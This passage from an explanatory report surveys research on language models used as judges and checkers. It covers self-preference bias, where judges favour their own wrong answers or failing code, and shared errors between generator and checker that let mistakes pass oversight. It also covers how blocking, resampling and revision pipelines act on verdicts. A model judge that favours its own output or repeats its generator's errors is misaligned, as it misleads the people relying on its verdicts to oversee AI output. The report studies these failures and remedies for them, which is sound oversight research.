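Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control. Suppose the judge has answered a question wrongly and a rival has answered it correctly. The researchers first measure the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to the rival's. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keep the rival's answer, and measure again. If several other models also got the question wrong, they average the results. The excess is:

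excess = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers another model's wrong answer)

For tasks without an answer key, such as translation, a majority of three outside models decided which answer was worse. The team repeated four earlier lines of experiments this way, with 16 judges and nine datasets.

They also split a judge's raw bias into two parts. The raw bias is how often the judge favours itself minus how often its answer really is better. Write *a* for the share of comparisons in which its own answer is better, *h* for how often it favours itself when it should lose, and *m* for how often it favours itself when it should win. Then:

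bias = (1 − *a*)*h* − *a*(1 − *m*)

The first term measures how often the judge wrongly favours its own answer, and the second how often it wrongly rejects it. Suppose the judge's own answer is better in 60 of 100 comparisons, and it picks that answer in 90% of those 60 and in 40% of the other 40. It then wrongly favours its own answer 16 times and wrongly rejects it 6 times. In total it picks its own answer 70 times instead of 60, a bias of 10 percentage points.

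The control shows how many of the 16 unearned wins are due to authorship. If the judge also favoured other models' wrong answers in 36% of those 40 cases, it would have chosen the wrong answer about 14 times whoever had written it, and authorship would account for fewer than two of the 16. A judge with a raw bias of zero can still make many errors. If this judge recognised only 44 of its 60 better answers, the 16 it missed would offset the 16 unearned wins. It would choose its own answer 60 times, the correct total, but get 32 comparisons wrong.

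### How much of the bias survives

Roytburg and colleagues describe their main result in two incompatible ways. According to the abstract, the results that remain statistically significant cover 89.6% of the measured self-preference, but according to the introduction, the judge's uncertainty explains 89.6% of it. Their results table supports the introduction, since the average reduction in measured self-preference is 89.6% across the 50 combinations of judge and task that don't involve news summaries. On average, these judges favoured their own wrong answers about 39% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 34% of the time.

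So roughly a tenth of the harmful self-preference survives the control. It is unevenly spread, however: 28 of all 54 combinations still show a significant excess. On MMLU, the excess grew steadily with the size of the Qwen2.5 judge:

| Qwen2.5 judge | Favours own wrong answer | Favours another's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 54% | 51% | 3 points |
| 7 billion | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
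| 14 billion | 60% | 47% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
| 72 billion | 62% | 43% | 19 points |

One objection is that a large model's mistakes may be more convincing than the replacements. The team checked this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so the two responses differed only in reasoning or wording. Averaged over the mathematics, MMLU and programming tasks, the excess was still about 8 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 13 for Llama-3.3-70B. Those two judges therefore favoured something in their own responses besides the answer.

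The news summaries gave the opposite result. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries about half the time, but favoured other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often. This weakens the original evidence for self-preference in summarisation but does not settle the matter. Some of the other models were newer, such as Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, and their inferior summaries may still have been better than the judges' own.

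### Checks against a list of criteria

Many evaluations now ask the judge to check an output against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the output either meets or fails, rather than to choose between two texts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 models on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a given test.

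The measure is a judge's false acceptance rate on its own output divided by its rate on output from other model families. If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the other families' failures, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1.

On simple instructions about the form of a text, most ratios were only slightly above 1, and two were clearly above 1. The ratios varied far more on programming tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8, GPT-oss-120B about 6 and GPT-5 about 20, while some judges showed no bias or a slight bias against their own output.

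GPT-5's ratio could be this large even if it rejected most of its own failures. Its verdicts on the programming tests were 97% accurate, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. Its own failures may also have been subtler than the other models'. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. But a program that is easy for the average judge may be hard for GPT-5. If GPT-5 misread the task when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when checking it. The ratio would then include these repeated errors as well as favouritism.

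The bias also extended to related models. GPT-5 passed failing outputs from GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, about 12 times as often as failing outputs from unrelated models. Judges favoured their own output more when they compared two texts directly than when they used rubrics or gave overall scores.

For a less clear-cut task, the team used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. They took the majority vote of five models as the reference. After they corrected for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself four to five extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. Neither Llama judge favoured itself on the ratio measure. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that concern communication or emergency referrals, and on those that describe a fault. Because the reference came from another set of model judges,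 these figures measure disagreement with a panel that may be wrong.

### Rankings of medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered every question, and each of the eight then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. For each answer, the team compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model that simply writes well is not mistaken for one that favours its own work.

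All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places. Four of them show why the choice of measure matters. (The average ranks follow from the published win rates and differences. Marks are out of 5.)

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank from other judges | Own mark minus others' mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | −0.75 |
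| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.64 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's marks for its own answers seem harsh, but it evidently marked its rivals' answers more harshly, because it ranked its own above 94% of them. Qwen 3.5 122B placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, but it ranked them above only 30% of its rivals', so a count of wins alone would not suggest that it favoured itself. Claude Opus 5 almost always placed its own answers first, but the other judges already placed them second on average, so it had little room to show more bias.

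The ranking criteria did not cause the effect. Without them, the average difference was still 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The difference was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Ansari and colleagues do not yet have doctors' ratings of the answers, so a judge that disagrees with the other seven could be right. That possibility is unlikely to explain why all eight disagreed in their own favour, but it makes the size of any single model's bias uncertain.

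### Models that favour other models

Not every study finds that models generally favour themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to everyday requests. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten, then had each of the 20 models choose between its own answer and an equal one.

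A model's choice counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The team took the share of these choices in which a model picked its own answer and subtracted a baseline. The baseline was how often the model consistently chose a designated answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat scored 31 points above its baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 23 points below.

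The baseline does not remove general preferences for a certain style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each answer in a pair takes a turn as the designated one, and the judge can choose only one of the two, whatever style it likes. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge makes consistent choices. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still score as self-preferring. The result also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini having judged correctly which answers were equal. Seven of the 20 models fell below the team's own standard for telling good answers from clearly worse ones, so their scores mean little.

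### Recognition, familiarity and shared standards

If model judges favoured their own output because they recognised it, revealing which model wrote each answer should strengthen the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Recognition from style could still contribute to the bias when names are hidden.

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that model judges favour their own output because it is familiar. According to Ansari and colleagues' summary of that work, judges gave higher ratings than people did to text with low *perplexity*, meaning text that the model can easily predict. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model because it generates text by choosing likely words. It could therefore favour its own writing without representing who wrote it. Pombal and colleagues found only limited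 support for this explanation in rubric scoring, where self-preference was more closely related to length and to the model's ability to recognise its own output.

A model may also apply the same standards when it writes and when it judges. If those standards favour completeness, it will write long, complete answers and rank such answers highly. The medical results fit this explanation too, since they compare one judge's preferences with the average of seven others. Hiding the author's name would not remove this bias, and replacing the judge with a closely related model might not either.

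### What reduces self-preference

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict has not consistently reduced self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of harmful choices, and that models trained for long reasoning had the lowest rates. But when Roytburg and colleagues added their control, step-by-step reasoning cut Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU from 23 points to 10 and raised Qwen2.5-14B's on the mathematics problems from slightly negative to 18. Reasoning may make a judge generally more accurate without making it more impartial. In the rubric tests, more reasoning effort did not reduce the self-preference of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

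Mahbub and Feng (2025) disguised answers by replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the whole answer, so that a judge could not rely on familiar wording. However, when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to that study's reading-comprehension task, two of the three judges favoured their own wrong answers less than other models', so those two had no self-preference for paraphrasing to remove. Paraphrasing also leaves the content unchanged, so it should do little if the judge favours its own kind of argument.

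Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, but the reduction was 70% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and averaged less than 20% for the other three. In tests by Pombal and colleagues, however, judges given one criterion at a time showed slightly more self-preference than judges given the whole list.

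A panel of judges is the better-supported remedy. When five models from different families voted on the programming tests, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 to about 4. On simple text instructions, where the bias was already small, the panel made no clear difference. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families. Pombal and colleagues expect that removing the bias completely will require changing the models, for example through training. The summarisation experiments suggest that training can shift self-preference, but they do not show that it can remove the bias without making the judge less accurate.

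### When it matters in a pipeline

Self-preference causes the most harm when a judge chooses between work by different authors. Suppose a pipeline collects answers from several models and has one of those models pick the best. If GPT-5.6 Sol judged the medical answers, its own answers, which the other judges ranked between fourth and fifth on average, would rise almost to the top, and the pipeline would often use them over better ones. The same problem arises when a model compares its own draft with a person's correction of it, or when developers use one company's model to rank models from every company.

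If all the candidates come from one model, a judge's bias towards its own output mostly cancels out. For example, if a judge adds one point to each of its own drafts, eight drafts with true scores from 2 to 9 would score from 3 to 10, and the best would still win. The bias can still affect the ranking if the judge favours some of its drafts more than others, for instance those with the most familiar wording.

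A filter judges each candidate separately, so the extra point can still change which ones pass. With a pass mark of 7, the judge would accept a draft that deserves a 6. As with self-attribution bias, a higher pass mark corrects this only if the judge adds the same amount to good and bad drafts.

Even a filter with no self-preference would let many wrong answers through. The judges that Roytburg's team tested favoured other models' wrong answers over correct ones about a third of the time. Having a judge check another model's answers instead of its own does not help if it cannot identify the wrong ones.

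## Errors that generator and checker share

A checker that treats every author alike can still pass a wrong answer, because it may make the same mistake as the generator. Such a *shared error* violates the third premise, that the checker's errors differ from the generator's. Engineers encountered shared errors long before language models, when they tried to make software safer by having several teams each write the same program.

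### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and a vote decides the output. If two programs each fail once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million runs. Some engineers also proposed using a second version as a checker, running two programs on a huge number of test cases and treating an output as correct whenever they agreed. This would save working out the right answers by hand. Both uses assumed that failures were independent, which nobody had tested rigorously.

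*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

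Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input fewer than 130 times in the million tests. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Programs written in different places also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of them.

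About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, considered only one of the two angles at which this happens. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either fault. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Another possibility was that compilers and tests catch random slips but miss common misunderstandings.

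Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had studied one small problem, and they thought several versions might still be worth having, but would add less reliability than calculations assuming independent failures predicted. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and 23 models, is consistent with this view, as combining versions improved reliability on average. However, programs that look different may still fail on the same inputs, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier research, which measured how much generated programs differ in syntax and meaning, does not show whether they do.

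### The shared-error formula

The same arithmetic applies to two models that each judge whether a claim is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* for cases where both accept the same false claim. Write *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the share of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then:

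share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of the false claims. The maximum is 5%, because the two cannot share more errors than the better one makes. The same two error rates therefore allow a tenfold difference in shared error:

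| Correlation ρ | False claims that both models accept | Share of the first model's errors that the second also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 50% |

If the first model is a generator and the second is its checker, the relevant figures are in the last column. A developer who tested the checker on a general collection of false claims would measure a false acceptance rate of 5% in all three rows, but the rate on the generator's own errors could be ten times as high.

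Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement, where two models both accept the same false claim, among 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They obtained each model's judgement from its probability of answering "Yes" and, separately, from a *probe*, a small classifier they trained on labelled claims to tell true from false using the numbers inside the model. When the two methods accepted equal shares of claims overall, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their outputs and 9.1% when judged by their probes.

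Nearly all of that improvement came from the probes being more accurate than the outputs, as their errors were no more independent. The product of the error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. On average, the second probe rejected only about four in ten of the false claims that the more accurate probe had accepted.

### Testing for shared errors with opposite claims

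The formula needs labels showing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that works without labels. They ask each model separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger" in place of "smaller". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error.

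The share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is a lower limit on false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each made up of a true claim and a false one that contradicts it, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds six shared errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim. The check misses these errors because the models' answers are consistent and look the same as agreement on the truth.

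The team proved that no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can recover those four cases without extra assumptions. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" on such a pair would turn the shared error into a shared correct answer without changing any verdict. The check is therefore least useful for the models developers most want to use, because when a model rarely contradicts itself, most of its errors are consistent.

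How much the check finds in practice varies widely. On three of the datasets, after the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could certify only 2% to 11% as false. The check also needs pairs of claims that can't both be true. The team built these mechanically from existing datasets, but a pipeline would have to generate them. If both claims in a pair were true, accepting both would wrongly count as a shared error.

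This experiment also differs from a pipeline because the models judged fixed claims that none of them had written. In a pipeline, the generator writes an answer because its training makes that answer likely, and it often adds reasoning to support the answer. A related checker may find both convincing. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may correlate more in that setting, but they did not test this.

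### Different models, same wrong answers

Two models that both miss a multiple-choice question can still choose different wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often they chose the same one, using records from two public leaderboards:

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
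| Same wrong option, when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong option, if both picked at random | 33% | 13% |

Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a checker that chooses the same wrong option as the generator will miss the error, whatever the reason for the agreement. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of those, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

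Two models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, by 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after adjusting for company and architecture. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong option about 13 points more often than an average pair. A developer who replaces the checker with a stronger model from another company may therefore gain less independence than the change of company suggests.

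Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect a model used as a judge. They used the answers of each company's most accurate model as the key for marking the other models. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it counted shared wrong answers as correct, and it tended to overrate models from its own company even more. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

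*CAPA*, a measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separates this kind of similarity from the agreement that comes with being right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of five-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on another 1%, so they would agree on 65% by chance. If they give the same answer on 79%, their CAPA is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also counts partial agreement when their top answers differ.

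In one study, nine judge models marked 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions, with no answer key and no multiple-choice options shown. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge marked correct, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects accuracy, because good models resemble other good models. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

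Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Faulty answer keys might partly explain it. If the key to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, and such cases make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

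These leaderboards do not include the strongest models of 2026, but it is not clear that the problem has gone away. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### When a model checks its own reading of a medical image

Leaderboard answers show that models make similar mistakes, but not what happens when a model checks a real mistake. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with medical images. Six small open models that accept both images and text answered questions from five collections, for example about which organ a scan shows or which side a finding is on. Each model then checked its own answers in a new call that contained the image, the question and the proposed answer.

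The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average, ranging from 46% for Phi-4-Multimodal to 92% for HuatuoGPT-Vision. The published averages imply that they also accepted about 81% of their correct answers. Youden's *J*, the difference between the two rates, was only about 0.1, so the check barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

#### Own errors and other models' errors

To test whether authorship mattered, the team had all six models judge more than 20,000 wrong answers from all six, each in a fresh context with the author hidden. Because a lenient checker would accept most wrong answers from any model, the analysis adjusted for each checker's leniency, and also for how convincing each model's errors were. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. For a checker that accepted half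 of the other models' wrong answers, this would mean accepting about 70% to 90% of its own.

Self-preference could produce the same pattern without any shared error. Jin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favoured their own correct answers too, but on average the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong ones. The difference was 26 points for Gemma 4 and close to zero for two other models, while Phi-4-Multimodal favoured its correct answers more than its wrong ones. Ordinary self-preference probably accounts for a large part of the effect.

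#### Solving the problem again

Better evidence of shared error comes from a test in which the model was not shown an answer it could prefer. The team had a model retry questions it had answered wrongly, without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the second attempt was correct only 8.3% of the time. Hiding the draft helped in Chain-of-Verification, but it does little if the model misreads the image the same way twice.

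When the image was swapped for a similar one, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the correct ones, though the substitute may sometimes have shown the same finding. On a smaller set, directing the models' attention to the relevant region by marking it or cropping the image to it did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong.

A fact that settled the question did help. The team asked whether a marked area lay left or right of the centre of an image, or above or below it, and gave the checker one of the area's coordinates. The relevant coordinate raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%, while the irrelevant one did not help. Even 57% is poor for a checker that has the deciding fact in its prompt, which suggests that missing evidence is not the only problem for these small models.

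#### Five rounds of feedback

The team also sent each verdict and its explanation back to the generator, which then answered again, for up to five rounds. Depending on the collection, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but had been accepted. Only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

#### A narrower question

Jin and colleagues designed a repair, called MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout and rechecks only answers that the ordinary check has accepted. Suppose the accepted answer places a patch of fluid in the left lung:

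1. In a fresh call, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer. Say it now answers "the right lung".
2. Another call receives both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would decide between them: on which side is the fluid?
3. A third call receives the image and this question, but neither answer, and records what the image shows.
4. A final call receives the record and the two answers in random order, and picks the one that the record supports. The original acceptance stands only if this is the original answer.

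The second answer thus serves to find a question worth asking and does not count as a vote. The table compares MirageCheck with the ordinary check and with the strongest alternative the team tried, in which the model describes the image before it sees the proposed answer. (The share of correct answers accepted follows from the published averages.)

| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Youden's *J* |
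|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 71% | 81% | 0.10 |
| Description first | 59% | 74% | 0.15 |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 0.20 |

(The paper also prints a second set of averages, in which false acceptance is 58.9% for the alternative and 39.5% for MirageCheck.)

MirageCheck roughly doubled *J*, but from a very low level. For a generator that is right 41% of the time, the precision formula gives about 45% correct among answers that pass the ordinary check and 50% among those that pass MirageCheck. In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept accuracy at 41.3%, preventing the decline but producing no improvement.

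MirageCheck took about nine model calls per question. On two of the collections, it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76%. Voting removes random errors, but it can still accept a wrong answer when most of the checks repeat the same misreading.

Disagreement between the two answers may not explain the gain. On one collection, withdrawing acceptance whenever the two attempts disagreed lowered false acceptance from 72% to 65%, while the full procedure lowered it to 40%. Apparently the two attempts had agreed on most of the wrong answers that the full procedure removed. Some of those rejections may be due to chance, since the final step has little basis for choosing between two answers that mean the same thing. They cannot all be due to chance, because withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random made the checker worse.

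### Whether another family's model helps

If a model repeats its own misreadings, the obvious remedy is a checker from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from one family with pairs from different families, using two kinds of probe:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accepted | 9.8% | 8.9% |
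| Correlation of errors, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accepted | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Errors were less correlated between models from different families, but shared false acceptance hardly changed, and it was slightly higher with the second kind of probe. This is because, according to the formula, correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest comes from the models' own error rates, which changing families does not reduce. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

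Other results favour checkers from a different model family than the generator. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification with such checkers, and in the rubric tests GPT-5 graded another OpenAI model's failing programs far more leniently than those of unrelated models.

These findings are compatible, partly because the studies compared different things. In the verifier-gain study, models gained least from checking themselves. The study of fixed claims never paired a model with itself, and such a pair would have shared every error as long as the model gave the same verdict twice. Replacing a same-model checker with any other model may therefore provide much of the benefit, and choosing one from another family may add less. Weaker generators in the other families may also explain part of the larger verifier gains.

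The two studies also use different denominators. A pipeline's false acceptance rate is a share of the generator's wrong answers, while false agreement is a share of all false claims, including those that the first model rejected. Where average accuracy was about equal within and across families, the first kind of probe missed around 21% of false claims, and false agreement was again 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. On the pipeline's measure, the second model accepted roughly 46% of the first model's errors within families and 43% across them, which is a larger difference but still a small one.

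What the checker reads probably matters more. The claims in the first study were short statements from datasets, and the probes classified them without any reasoning. Lu and colleagues gave their checkers full solutions written by the generator. Habits shared within a model family, such as a typical way of setting up a problem, can lead a related model to accept a wrong solution, but a one-sentence claim leaves little room for them. This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither study tests it.

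For someone choosing a checker, accuracy and independence both count, and the formula shows how they trade off. Suppose the generator errs on 20% of false claims, and take the first probe's correlations of 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The table gives the share of the generator's errors that the checker would also accept:

| | Checker that accepts 20% of false claims | Checker that accepts 10% |
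|---|---|---|
| Same family | 49% | 32% |
| Different family | 41% | 26% |

In this example, halving the checker's error rate helps more than changing its family, and an accurate checker from the generator's family does better than a less accurate one from another family. A more accurate model may also have more correlated errors, as the leaderboard studies found, which would reduce some of the advantage. But the correlation for the accurate same-family checker would have to rise from 0.36 to more than 0.51 before the less accurate checker became the better choice.

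These correlations are averages, and pairs vary so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular pair. A team can instead collect the generator's own wrong answers and measure how many each candidate checker accepts, but this requires labels. Without labels, a team with access to the models' internals can at least decide which accepted claims to review first. Gorbett and colleagues ranked the claims that two probes had both accepted by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting them. Among the tenth that came closest, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the jointly accepted claims.

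This ranking will also miss some shared errors, because both models can be confidently wrong. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that many shared errors concern claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. If so, a checker from another model family will often have learned the same misconception from similar text.

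## What is done with the verdict: rejecting, resampling and revising

Catching an error does not correct it, so the pipeline still has to act on the verdict. The fourth premise is that it does so usefully. The pipeline can block a rejected answer, discard it and draw another, send the checker's criticism back for a revision, or pass the answer to a person. A checker that is useful for one of these actions may be useless or harmful for another.

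### Blocking an answer or passing it to a person

In the earlier example, a generator answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the pipeline blocks everything the checker rejects, users receive 630 correct answers, 120 wrong ones and 250 blanks. Blocking removes 180 wrong answers but also 70 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

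*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a case in which blocking lowered a coding agent's score. The agent's first patch solved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. When a checker model blocked every patch that it scored below 0.5, the share fell to 25.1%, because the checker rejected almost a quarter of the working patches. However, the benchmark scores a missing patch the same as a wrong one, while a developer may prefer no patch to a wrong one that they have to debug.

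If a person reviews the 250 rejected answers and corrects the wrong ones, the number of correct answers rises to 880 out of 1,000. Reviewing only the rejected answers is a good use of the reviewer's time, because 72% of them are wrong, compared with 30% of all answers. But the reviewer never sees the 120 wrong answers that the checker accepted.

Reviewers can also misjudge what they do see. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes economic theory research done with language models, treats every fault the checker reports as a lead to investigate. Some were false alarms, such as mismatched conventions or demands for needless generality. The author had to separate these from the real faults and did not measure how often this sorting went wrong.

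### Drawing again until the checker accepts

If the generator can try again, rejecting a correct answer costs only another call. Suppose the pipeline draws up to *N* answers, submits the first one that the checker accepts, and submits nothing if it rejects them all. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* derives the share of questions that end with a correct answer, where *A* is the checker's acceptance rate:

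share correct = precision × (1 − (1 − *A*)^*N*)

In the example, *A* is 75% and precision is 84%, so the share is 63% after one draw, 79% after two and 83% after three. It never passes 84%, because extra draws make the checker more likely to accept something without making an accepted answer more likely to be right.

In the resampling tests by Lu and colleagues, the actual improvement tracked verifier gain more closely at ten draws than at three, as expected if verifier gain is the limit that improvement approaches with more draws.

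The formula assumes that all questions are equally hard for the generator, which is rarely true. On a set of 128 mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B's answers were correct 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten draws would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

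#### Questions the generator never solves

Suppose a generator always solves 70 of 100 questions and never solves the other 30. Its checker is better than the one above and accepts 90% of correct answers and only 10% of wrong ones. On one of the 30 unsolved questions, the chance that the checker rejects ten wrong answers in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The other 65% of the time, it accepts a wrong answer.

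| Draws allowed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3 | 95% |
| 2 | 69.3 | 5.7 | 92% |
| 3 | 69.9 | 8.1 | 90% |
| 10 | 70 | 19.5 | 78% |
| No limit | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The second draw adds about six correct answers and three wrong ones, but the third adds more wrong answers than correct ones. With no limit on draws, the checker eventually accepts an answer to every question, and accuracy falls to what the generator would achieve without a checker. If the questions had been equally hard, precision would have stayed at 95% however many draws the pipeline allowed.

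The 65% figure also assumes that every wrong draw has an independent 10% chance of passing. If the generator keeps giving the same wrong answer and the checker keeps giving the same verdict, ten draws are no more likely than one to let an error through. Real checkers fall between these two cases. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. On questions that tend to produce such answers, an error may pass on the first or second draw.

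Checking each draw several times does not reliably solve the problem. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) notes that errors need not shrink with each extra check as fast as they would if the checks were independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared a majority vote of nine judge calls with a single call. The vote brought no real benefit on MATH-500, where it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gained up to 4.8 points because a smaller share of the wrong answers got a majority of the votes.

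### Imperfect tests and the limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this problem in code generation in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Models wrote at least 200 solutions to each exercise in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each exercise's original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which of the accepted programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers.

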